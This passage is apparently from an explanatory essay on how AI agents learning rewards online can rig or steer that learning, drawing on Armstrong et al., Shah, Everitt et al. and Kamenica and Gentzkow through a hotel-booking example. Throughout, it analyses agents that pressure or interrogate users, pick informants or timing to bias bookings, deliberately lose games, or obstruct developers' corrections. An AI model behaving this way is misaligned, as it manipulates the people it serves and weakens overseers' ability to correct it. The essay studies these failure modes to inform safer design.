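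The third assumption makes a forced answer worthless to the agent. The proof doesn't need this assumption, since a coherent agent with a wrong observation model still expects its beliefs to stay the same on average, even though it is mistaken about what will happen. An agent that reads a forced answer as a plain one thinks both are worth 6.3, although forcing an answer actually yields 5, so it has no motive either to force one or to refrain.

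*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that in an assistance game, either player can compute the agent's posterior for any given human policy. A person in the game could therefore work out how the agent would interpret her words. Outside the game, designers have to estimate how people answer, including under pressure.

### What a fixed average leaves open

All three ways of asking in the table produce the same average belief but different bookings. The agent books the sea half the time after a plain question, about 80 per cent of the time after the leading question, and always after irresistible pressure. Conservation of expected evidence therefore doesn't stop an agent's actions from heavily favouring one outcome. In this example the value of information keeps the agent from pressing, because the spread of beliefs after a plain question is more useful for choosing a room.

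With different payoffs, an agent that meets all three assumptions can prefer the leading question. Suppose the best seaside room is worth 28 instead of 10. The plain question is now worth 14.4 and the leading question about 14.7. Booking the mountains for someone who wants the sea is now the worse mistake, and a traveller who still says "mountains" after a leading question almost certainly means it. The agent hasn't deceived itself, and its choice produces more reward on average. But an observer would see an assistant steering people towards the sea, and fewer of the travellers who want the mountains would get them. How far an agent can go in choosing its evidence is a separate question from whether it can expect to shift its average belief.

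The average also depends on whose probabilities we use to calculate it. A traveller who knows that she wants the sea expects a plain question to raise the agent's probability that she does from 50 to 82 per cent on average, since she will answer correctly nine times out of ten. She can teach the agent because she knows something it doesn't. Similarly, the agent can plan to mislead her when it knows more than she does. If it knows that the mountain road is safe and tells her that it is dangerous, it can expect her to think the road more dangerous than she did before. The rule doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the agent can plan to do to its own beliefs.

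## Learning rules that the agent can steer

A Bayesian agent gains nothing by forcing an answer, but a capable planner attached to a simple learning rule can gain a great deal. The rule infers the reward from everything that has happened, so the planner can choose actions that lead the rule to infer a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, works out when this is possible. "Online" means that the agent is still learning the reward while it acts to maximise it.

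Suppose the agent in the booking case, where the seaside is worth 10 and the mountains 4, uses a rule that accepts the traveller's latest answer as the truth instead of Bayes' rule. If the agent asks plainly, it scores 10 when she says "seaside" and 4 when she says "mountains", for an average of 7. If it presses her, she always says "seaside", so it scores 10 every time.

| How the agent asks | Score by the literal rule | True reward |
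|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 7 | 6.3 |
| With pressure nobody resists | 10 | 5 |

The literal rule removes the ceiling of 7 that a Bayesian agent faces, so the agent presses her.

A literal rule can be harmless until the agent gains a new ability. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a bot that controls access to the private part of an internet forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, and the rule is that anyone who gives the password has that right. While the bot only checks passwords, it cannot affect who knows them. Once it can write to users, it has a motive to tell them the password while nominally asking for it, because it earns reward for each user who gives it correctly.

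### One rule under three sets of beliefs

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child scores 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if the goal is medicine. Whether the child can steer this process depends on what it expects its parents to say.

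| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

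In the first row the child chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift its expected result in this way, and unriggable if the expected result is the same whatever the agent does. To state this exactly, let h be a history, meaning everything the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability the rule gives to reward R after that history. The process is unriggable if

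Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π. The inner sum is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the rule's probabilities. The condition has to hold from every point in the interaction onwards, as well as from the start.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Let μ (mu) stand for an environment, which is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, including what each parent would answer. The process is uninfluenceable if each environment already fixes how likely each reward is to be the right one, P(R | μ), and the rule only reports what the agent's evidence implies about that:

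P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

When both parents favour the same career, the child can discover which one it is from either parent.

When all four combinations are equally likely, no such fact exists. Suppose the environment is one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so if the rule reports a fact, banking must be right in that environment. But a child in the same environment who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is right. Both can't be true, so the child's choice of parent determines which career counts as right, even though it can't change the odds of either.

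Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If the rule only reports what the evidence implies about the environment, then

Σ_h P(h | π) × P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ) × P(R | μ)

and the policy π no longer appears on the right-hand side. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

### Giving up reward for certain

An agent with a riggable learning process may give up reward to get the goal it wants. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be the goal, and knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

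| Whom the child asks | Value if the goal is banking | Value if the goal is medicine | Goal that the answer sets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better for both a future banker and a future doctor, but the child asks the mother because it compares a reward of 9 with a reward of 1. In the paper's terms, a policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy π if R(h) > R(h′) for every reward R that the rule could select, every history h that could follow from π and every history h′ that could follow from π′.

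The definition has to require certainty because a sensible policy can lower every reward on average, as Armstrong points out in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Suppose an agent can find out which of two equally likely rewards is correct, then raise that reward by 1 while lowering the other by 2. Averaged over both possibilities, each reward falls by 0.5. But the correct reward always rises by 1, so the agent should go ahead.

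Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is unriggable, the policy that scores best by it never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its rewards produces an agent that does make such a sacrifice. A relabelling keeps the process's reactions to events the same but changes which reward function each reaction selects. Subtracting 1 from both rewards whenever the child asks the mother is a relabelling, and it turned an opportunistic child into a self-defeating one.

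The second result doesn't predict how often agents with riggable learning rules will behave this badly, since the rewards in the proof were chosen to produce the sacrifice. A designer with a riggable rule might have rewards for which the problem never arises. But designers usually turn to reward learning because they can't write the rewards down, so it is hard for them to check whether their rewards avoid the problem.

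### Why a fixed average is not enough

An agent can also manipulate some unriggable processes. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss decides both which side an agent plays in a chess game and which side must win for it to get a reward. By default, these are the same side. Before the toss, the agent can invert the rewards without changing sides, so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins.

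The chance of ending up with the reward for a white win is 50 per cent whether or not the agent inverts, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent can beat its opponent 60 per cent of the time and can almost always lose when it tries to, inverting raises its score from 0.6 to almost 1. It then loses on purpose, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

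A fixed average determines how often the agent ends up with each reward, but not which reward it gets in which situation. An agent trying to discover which result its owner already wanted could not gain by inverting, because inverting would not change what she wanted.

The booking assistant could exploit the same gap without pressuring anyone. Suppose its rule treats whatever is in the log as the traveller's wish, and the agent can fill in the log by tossing a coin. The coin picks the sea half the time, as her own answers do, so both methods score 7 under the rule. But half of the coin's entries are wrong, so the true reward from tossing it is only 3.5, compared with 6.3 from asking her. If asking her takes even slightly more effort, the agent tosses the coin.

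The result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable has a partial converse. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history. An agent therefore behaves identically under both. Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has a fixed opinion about the child's career and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child sees exactly what it would have seen with two independent parents, but its question now reveals an opinion that was already fixed.

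This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because the rewards in the constructed process can be strange. With four ordinary environments in place of the ghost, the construction makes the right reward 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker". When they would disagree, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. Averaging over the environments consistent with any given answer yields the right reward for that answer, but nobody would have chosen these individual rewards as goals. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent following it would still throw the game.

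Unriggable processes that do not track a fact are also fragile, because new information can make them riggable. The child with independent parents can't tilt the odds, but only because "mother says banker, father says doctor" happens to be exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks she will say "banker" with 80 per cent probability, while the father remains at 50 per cent. Asking her is then worth 8.2 and asking him 5.5, so the child can rig the process by choosing whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would have learned just as much about the father's answer from the diary, and would still have nothing to gain by choosing between them.

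### Learning a fact, but the wrong one

Even an uninfluenceable process can teach the agent the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, his summary of the paper for a general audience, Armstrong imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one of whom always lies. One procedure is to ask a randomly chosen guard and accept the answer. A second is to make sure which guard is truthful, then ask that one and accept the answer.

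The agent can steer the second procedure, even though it looks more responsible. Suppose death is easier to provide than cake, and the agent is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake". The agent can avoid becoming fully sure, so that the rule never commits it to cake, and use the delay to make the guard say "death". It cannot steer the first procedure this way, because a randomly chosen guard's answer is a fact about the world. That answer is not what anyone wanted to know, though, since "cake" could come from an honest guard reporting that people like cake or from a liar reporting the opposite of what they like.

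A reader of the post raised the case of an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the number of times the human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change what the reward is, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. Uninfluenceability therefore prevents the agent from steering how evidence determines the reward, but not from manipulating a person whose behaviour the reward counts. Designers still have to choose a suitable reward.

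### Three failures on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career example in a four-by-three grid. The father is one step west of the agent's starting square and the mother two steps east, with money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. A banker gets a reward of 10 for the money, a doctor gets 1 for the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which career is right. If it asks neither, its learning rule stays evenly split between the two careers.

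The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that uses trial and error to estimate how much reward each action leads to. The experimenters compared an ordinary agent, which follows the rule as stated, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They took her answer as the true reward and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

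| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own rule | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
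| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule responds only to answers it has heard. It therefore walks to her and back before collecting the money. Going straight to the money would be better by 0.4 for both a banker and a doctor, so the agent sacrifices a small amount of reward with certainty.

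In the second case the agent chooses not to ask. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", and the money would then be worth nothing to it. If it doesn't ask, it keeps giving the banker's reward half the weight, so it scores 4.9 for taking the money. Its true reward is -0.1, the penalty for the step. This agent never pressures or deceives anyone, so an observer looking only for tampering might miss the problem.

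The third result depends on the experimenters' decision to count only the mother's answer as true. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and loses an average of 2.75 points of true reward as a result. If the father's answer had counted instead, the agent would have done nothing wrong. The first two results depend less on whose answer counts, because going straight to the money is better under either career in the first and both parents agree in the second. All four cases are tiny worlds with known probabilities, so they confirm that the pathologies follow from the rules but don't measure how often larger systems would show them.

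### Asking what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general fix, which Armstrong and colleagues introduce with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot influence that reward. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If they specify the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour had they never switched it on, the agent again has no influence over the reward. It can still write a message, but the message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

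To apply this to any learning rule, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the reward in each environment as whatever the rule would have learned under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

If the default policy in the booking case is to ask plainly, the agent's goal becomes to book whatever the traveller would have named in reply to a plain question. An answer given under pressure doesn't reveal that, so pressing is worth 5 under the new rule, compared with 7 for asking plainly, and the agent asks plainly. Its true reward is 6.3, because one plain answer in ten is wrong but still counts as correct under the new rule.

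The paper also describes an algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the reward after each action so that the average never changes. With plain asking as the default, it works well here. A forced "seaside" leaves the agent with half the seaside reward plus half the mountain reward, much as Bayes' rule would. With pressing as the default, a plain "seaside" gives the agent 1.5 times the seaside reward minus half the mountain reward, so it would actively avoid anything a mountain lover might enjoy. Both repairs therefore depend on the designers choosing a default policy that produces sensible answers.

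The counterfactual repair can also make an agent ignore useful feedback. Suppose the traveller sees the room the agent proposed, notices the stairs, and says for the first time that she needs a lift. Under the default policy, she would never have seen the room or mentioned the lift, so an agent that strictly follows the repaired rule would treat her correction as irrelevant to its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. For example, if developers find that travellers misunderstand the question, they will want to change the rule. An agent that scores by whichever rule is in force then has an incentive to hasten or obstruct the change, depending on which rule is easier to satisfy. The developers could remove that incentive by making the rule permanent, but the agent would then go on serving the flawed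 version. They would also have to define in advance, in terms the agent can apply, what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a problem for the claim that uncertain agents welcome correction, because the surest way to stop an agent from steering its learning rule is to prevent anyone from correcting it.

A reader of Armstrong's earlier post proposed a simpler remedy: the agent could choose each action using its current estimate of the reward and update that estimate only after seeing the result. In the booking case, the agent values a seaside room at 5 and a mountain room at 2, and plans as though these values would never change. It therefore gains nothing by pressing the traveller. It also sees no value in asking her, because it doesn't anticipate learning from her reply, so it books the seaside room at once. Armstrong objected that the estimate still depends on the agent's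 earlier actions.

### Shah and Armstrong on rigging

Shortly before the paper came out in 2020, Armstrong argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* that giving an AI a prior over human preferences achieves little. A person's preferences can't be inferred from facts about her behaviour without an assumption that connects the two, which he calls a bridging law. With a bad bridging law, he argued, preference learning has bad results from almost any prior, and it may be optimal for the agent to change the person instead of serving her.

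Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that an agent could go badly wrong in this way but doubted that it would be rigging anything. He described a system with two parts. An estimator updates its probabilities over rewards by a fixed rule and, at the end, calculates the total reward for the episode. An actor with an accurate model of the world tries to maximise that total. Shah accepted that the best policy for such an actor is to rig the estimator, but questioned why anyone would pair a clever actor with a naive estimator. In an assistance game, a single agent does both jobs.

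The difference shows up in what each agent maximises. Write Q(R | h) for the estimator's probabilities:

Actor: Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R Q(R | h) R(h)

Assistance game: Σ_R P(R) × Σ_h P(h | R, π) R(h) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, π) R(h)

The objective on the second line scores a policy by the reward it would earn under each hypothesis about what the human wants, weighted by the prior. It can be rearranged into the same form as the first, with the agent's own posterior in place of Q. The two objectives can therefore differ only where the estimator's conclusions differ from those the actor would reach. After the agent presses the traveller, the literal estimator puts the probability that she wants the sea at 100 per cent, while the actor's own posterior is 50 per cent. The first objective therefore values pressing at 10, and the second values it at 5.

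Shah concluded that an actor can trick an estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the actor knows something that the estimator doesn't. An optimal policy for an assistance game must respect conservation of expected evidence, so it cannot rig what it learns. He also claimed that an agent whose game contains a false model of human behaviour would draw false conclusions and act on them, possibly with terrible results, but would not set out to produce false conclusions just because they are easier to satisfy.

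Armstrong replied that the two parts need not disagree. What an outside observer calls a bias may be, by the agent's bridging law, a perfectly good way to satisfy the human. He gave the argument a precise form with a conditional reward, which for the booking case would be

R = I(she says "seaside") × R_sea + I(she says "mountains") × R_mountains

where I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. An agent that is certain of this reward has nothing left to learn and violates no rule of probability. It presses her anyway, because "seaside" leads to 10 and "mountains" to 4. From the outside, its behaviour is identical to rigging.

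Designers can't simply ban conditional rewards, since many ordinary wants are conditional. A person wants food when she is hungry but not when she is full. One could also describe this as a single, unconditional wish not to be hungry, but an agent would act the same way under either description. Armstrong inferred that calling the reward "fixed" means little.

Shah accepted the examples and narrowed his claim. He argued only that an agent with an optimal policy for some assistance game won't rig its learning relative to that game's prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes an agent safe. If the prior or the updating rule is bad, the agent will behave badly because of that flaw, not because it has steered its own beliefs. He also agreed that assistance games are far from solving the problem of people who acquire new preferences. Armstrong added a note to his reply saying that he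 seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point.

Armstrong agreed that an agent cannot rig a process whose prior and updates concern things beyond its influence, but he was still concerned that many riggable processes look like this. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. The agent starts with even odds on heads and tails, may look at the coin in an hour, and will then update on what it sees. This process has a prior and an updating rule, but the agent can rig it if it can also turn the coin over. "Start at 50-50 and update on what the programmer says" has the same flaw if the agent can influence the programmer.

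Shah and Armstrong agreed about the mathematics but warned about different mistakes. Shah's argument applies to an agent that plans and infers with the same probabilities about a reward it cannot change. Armstrong's shows that a designer can't tell whether an agent is of that kind just because it has a prior. Standard RLHF has the structure that Shah considered vulnerable, with the fitted reward function as the estimator and the model in training as the actor. The trained model can therefore come to exploit errors that the reward function cannot correct. Collecting new human judgements during training can fix some of those errors, but only if the judges can tell when a high-scoring answer is bad.

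## Choosing which evidence arrives

An agent that plans and infers with the same probabilities cannot expect to push its beliefs towards a convenient reward. But it still decides whom to ask, what to ask, when to ask and how hard to press for an answer. These choices affect what it learns, and therefore which room the traveller gets. To predict these choices, we need to know how much the agent values evidence.

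### Why the agent does not avoid free evidence

Good's 1967 theorem, which underlies the off-switch result, also applies to asking questions. It implies that a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by hearing free evidence before it acts. In the booking case, the seaside is again worth 10 to a traveller who wants the seaside, and the mountains are worth 4 to one who wants the mountains. Each wish has a prior of 0.5, and the traveller answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. The table splits each plan's expected reward by her answer.

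| Plan | She says "seaside" | She says "mountains" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the sea | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Book the mountains | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Hear her, then book the better room | 4.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

Without her answer, the agent has to book the same room in both cases, and the best it can expect is 5. With her answer, it can take the larger number in each column. Adding up the largest number in each column can never give less than the total for a single room. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which makes this comparison for any number of answers and actions:

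Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Here g(k, j) is the probability of answer k times the expected reward of action j after that answer. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government choosing tax rates. If the government can pick the best scheme for each state, the country does at least as well as under any uniform scheme.

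Ahmed and Salow point out that an observation is "free" only if it requires no money or time, forgoes no other opportunities, and does not affect whatever the success of the action depends on. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the last condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. An assistant makes the same mistake if it phones a traveller at three in the morning to find out whether she minds late calls, because the call may itself disturb her.

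The agent must also be able to tell which evidence it has received. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty positions. If the hand is at 52, a glance rules out everything except 51, 52 and 53. Two of those are odd, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd, although it is even. The same error occurs at every position. If bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she will buy the losing bet whenever she looks, so she does better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what she learns from a glance. An assistant might have the same problem when it judges a traveller's mood from her voice, though not when it receives the typed word "seaside".

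When these conditions hold, a Bayesian agent with a correct model has no reason to stay ignorant, unlike the agent that had a riggable rule and asked neither parent.

### What a question is worth

Asking most questions has some downside, even if it only tries the traveller's patience. If a traveller is right 90 per cent of the time, her answer has a value of 1.3. When the downside of asking is greater than that, the agent books the seaside without asking her.

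Now suppose she is right only 70 per cent of the time. If she says "mountains", the agent still thinks it 30 per cent likely that she wants the sea. A seaside room is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and a mountain room 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the agent books the seaside, as it would if she had said "seaside". Her answer never changes the booking, so the agent gains nothing by hearing it.

An informant who makes both kinds of error equally often is worth 7q − 5, where q is the probability of a correct answer, provided q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Below that, the informant is worth nothing. Other informants don't fit the formula:

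| Whom the agent asks | Expected reward | Most the agent would pay to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One person, right 70% of the time | 5.0 | 0 |
| Two such people, with independent errors | 5.53 | 0.53 |
| One person, right 80% of the time | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| The traveller, right 90% of the time | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Her husband, whose only errors are towards "seaside" | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Asking just one of the two people has no value to the agent, but asking both has a value of 0.53, because the agent books the mountains if both say "mountains". An agent that evaluates each question separately would ask neither person.

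The husband in the table always says "seaside" if his wife wants the sea, but he also says it 30 per cent of the time when she wants the mountains. He is right 85 per cent of the time, less often than she is. The agent still prefers to ask him because, as with the leading question, his answers never lead it to make the worse mistake of sending a sea lover to the mountains. But a traveller who wants the mountains now gets them 70 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the agent has raised the share of seaside bookings from 50 to 65 per cent just by choosing whom to ask.

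These rankings depend on the rewards as well as the informants. If both rooms were worth 10, the person who is right 70 per cent of the time would be worth 2, and the agent would prefer the traveller to her husband. So the agent can ignore a person's feedback because her wish is worth little, even if she expresses it as clearly as anyone else. Ignoring her produces more reward on average if the 4 and the 10 are right, but she can't correct those numbers by answering the agent's question, because no answer of hers changes what it does.

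Timing works in a similar way. Suppose the traveller is tired and would be right 70 per cent of the time tonight, but 90 per cent of the time after a night's sleep. Waiting to ask is then worth 1.3, minus any loss from the delay. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone else takes the last mountain room overnight, her answer is worth only 0.78, because it can change the booking only while that room is available. An agent that shares her interests weighs these risks for her, but one that preferred the seaside could wait to ask until the mountain room was gone.

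### What a direct learner wants from its data

The examples so far assume that the agent values her answer only for what it reveals. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) work out when this is true. They study what they call direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the true reward and treats whatever the user provides as data about it. They count the assistance game as an example.

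In the running example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's programmed reward function initially rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the reward function. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that maximises its programmed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits her as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the designers add an untrustworthy source of updates, the direct learner learns nothing from it.

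Everitt and colleagues generalise from this example using a causal influence diagram, a map of what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow shows that one thing influences another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

In the map of the booking case, a circle represents what the traveller wants. Solid arrows run from it to her answer and to the final reward. Another solid arrow runs from the agent's choice of question to her answer. A dotted arrow runs from her answer to the agent's choice of room, and solid arrows run from that choice to the room she gets and from the room to the reward.

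The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Her answer is on such a path, but every path from her answer to the reward goes through the agent's own choice of room. Her answer can therefore raise the reward only by helping the agent choose, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

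The result needs three assumptions, each of which says that some arrow is missing from the map:

1. The data are private to the agent, so they don't affect the state of the world directly. This fails if the traveller gives her feedback by cancelling the room, a case that needs separate treatment.
2. The data carry no information about how the world will change, because what the user wants has no direct effect on it. This fails if a traveller who wants the mountains is likely to walk out of a seaside hotel. The agent might then want her answer as a forecast of what she will do.
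3. The rewards don't depend on the data. This fails if the company scores each booking by how well it fits her answer, which is feedback as score.

Under the first and third assumptions, the data can affect the reward only through the agent's decisions. The second ensures that the data can inform the agent only about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under all three, a direct learner's only possible aim for the user's data is to make them more informative about the true reward.

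If the diagram is correct, this conclusion holds however capable the agent becomes, because greater capability doesn't add paths to the diagram. A missing arrow rules out an incentive, but the presence of an arrow shows only that one is possible.

The conclusion also places no limit on how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about her preferences. They add that an agent which cannot influence what it learns might still speed up its learning by undesirable means.

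Relentless questioning can make her answer more informative, unlike the pressure that made every traveller say "seaside". Suppose an hour of it makes her answer right 99 per cent of the time. By the formula above, her answer is then worth 1.93, which is 0.63 more than her answer to the plain question. If she minds the interrogation enough that the harm to her exceeds 0.63, an agent that knows this will ask the plain question. If the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she minds, with a harm of 5, and a 90 per cent chance that she doesn't mind at all, the expected harm is 0.5. That is less than the 0.63 gain, so the agent interrogates her.

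Higher stakes make the problem worse. If both rooms were worth a hundred times as much and her distress stayed the same, interrogation would be worth an extra 63, and even a guaranteed harm of 5 wouldn't deter the agent.

A defender can say that people obviously dislike interrogation, so any reasonable prior over rewards will include a large penalty for it. That reply works if the designers have a reasonable prior, but then her protection comes from the penalty, not from the agent's uncertainty. In this example, the agent has a reason to interrogate her only because it is uncertain which room she wants.

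### An honest test that steers the verdict

Economists have studied how far someone can influence a decision just by choosing which evidence to gather. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants a correct verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

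The prosecutor's best investigation always returns "guilty" if the defendant is guilty. If he is innocent, it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise. The result is "guilty" in 60 per cent of cases, made up of the 30 per cent in which the defendant is guilty and 0.7 × 3/7 = 30 per cent in which he is innocent. After a "guilty" result, the judge therefore thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, but a slightly more accurate investigation would have almost the same effect without this assumption.

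| Investigation | Judge's possible beliefs in guilt | Average belief | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 0% or 100% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 0% or 50% | 30% | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60 per cent of all defendants. Her beliefs satisfy conservation of expected evidence, since her average belief in guilt after seeing the evidence, 0.6 × 50 per cent plus 0.4 × 0 per cent, equals her prior of 30 per cent. But she is no more likely to reach the right verdict than if nobody had investigated. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, and he does so without lying or hiding anything.

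Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, the sender can find a test that produces any spread of beliefs he wants, as long as the average belief equals the prior. Conservation of expected evidence is therefore the only limit that Bayesian reasoning places on him. The model does give the sender a good deal of power, since he can commit to a test and the judge believes the result. But Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal.

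Shah argues that an actor can trick an estimator only if the estimator is badly calibrated or knows less than the actor. In this example, the judge is perfectly calibrated, and the prosecutor knows nothing that she doesn't. He doesn't trick her, but he still gets twice as many convictions as he would if she knew who was guilty. If one part of a system selects evidence and another part with different goals draws conclusions and acts on them, the first part can steer the second even if the second is a perfect Bayesian.

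### Shared goals and nearly shared goals

An agent in an assistance game chooses its evidence and then acts on it, so it is both prosecutor and judge, which removes the prosecutor's motive. If p is the agent's probability that the traveller wants the sea, its expected reward is the larger of 10p and 4(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a V-shaped curve that is lowest at p = 2/7, where the two rooms are equally good, and rises towards both ends, where the agent is certain. Evidence spreads the possible values of p towards the ends without changing their average. Because the curve is V-shaped, this spreading can raise the agent's average reward but never lower it.

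Skyrms found the same argument in two manuscript pages that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the corresponding result for two people, that if the sender's payoff curves upwards as a function of the receiver's belief, his best policy is to reveal everything. A sender who shares the receiver's goals always has such a payoff. The prosecutor's payoff instead jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt reaches 50 per cent, so he tries to bring the judge to exactly that belief in as many cases as he can.

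Now suppose that, through a small design error, the assistant values any seaside booking at 1 more than the booking's true reward. The assistant only chooses the question, and a clerk who wants the best room for the traveller reads the answer and makes the booking. The assistant can ask the traveller a free question that she answers correctly 75 per cent of the time.

| The assistant's choice | Expected true reward | Value to the assistant |
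|---|---|---|
| Don't ask, so the clerk books the sea | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask the question that she gets right 75% of the time | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Ask a question that she gets right 90% of the time | 6.3 | 6.8 |

If the 75 per cent question is the only one available, the assistant declines to ask it, although it is free and would benefit the traveller. This is because after the answer "mountains", the clerk would book a mountain room worth 3 over a seaside room worth 2.5, while the assistant values the seaside room at 3.5. If the 90 per cent question is available, the assistant asks it, because a clear answer would lead both of them to prefer the same room. A small bias therefore distorts the assistant's choice only when the evidence would leave a close decision. Those are also the cases in which an observer would find it hardest to tell bias from a reasonable judgement that the question wasn't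 worth asking.

But a small difference in goals can have a large effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobby group that commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, while the lobby wants a weighted average of that policy and a fixed target of its own. If the weight on society's best policy is above one half, the lobby does best to commission a fully revealing study. Below one half, it does best to commission none. A small change in the weight around one half can therefore take the politician from full information to none. Moving the lobby's target further away changes nothing, because the lobby's choice in this model depends on how strongly its preferred policy responds to the facts.

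Bringing the goals closer together can reduce how much information the sender provides. If the judge were willing to convict at a 40 per cent probability of guilt instead of 50, her preferences would be closer to the prosecutor's. He could then use a less accurate test and win convictions in 75 per cent of cases. Developers therefore can't infer how closely an agent shares their goals from how much evidence it collects for them.

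The decision-maker can protect herself by getting evidence that the sender didn't choose. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that after a "guilty" result, even a little more information would make the judge better off, because she is exactly indifferent between the two verdicts. Likewise, the clerk could ask the traveller the 75 per cent question directly, and the traveller would gain the 0.25 that she had lost because the assistant stayed silent.

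## When the agent's model of human feedback is wrong

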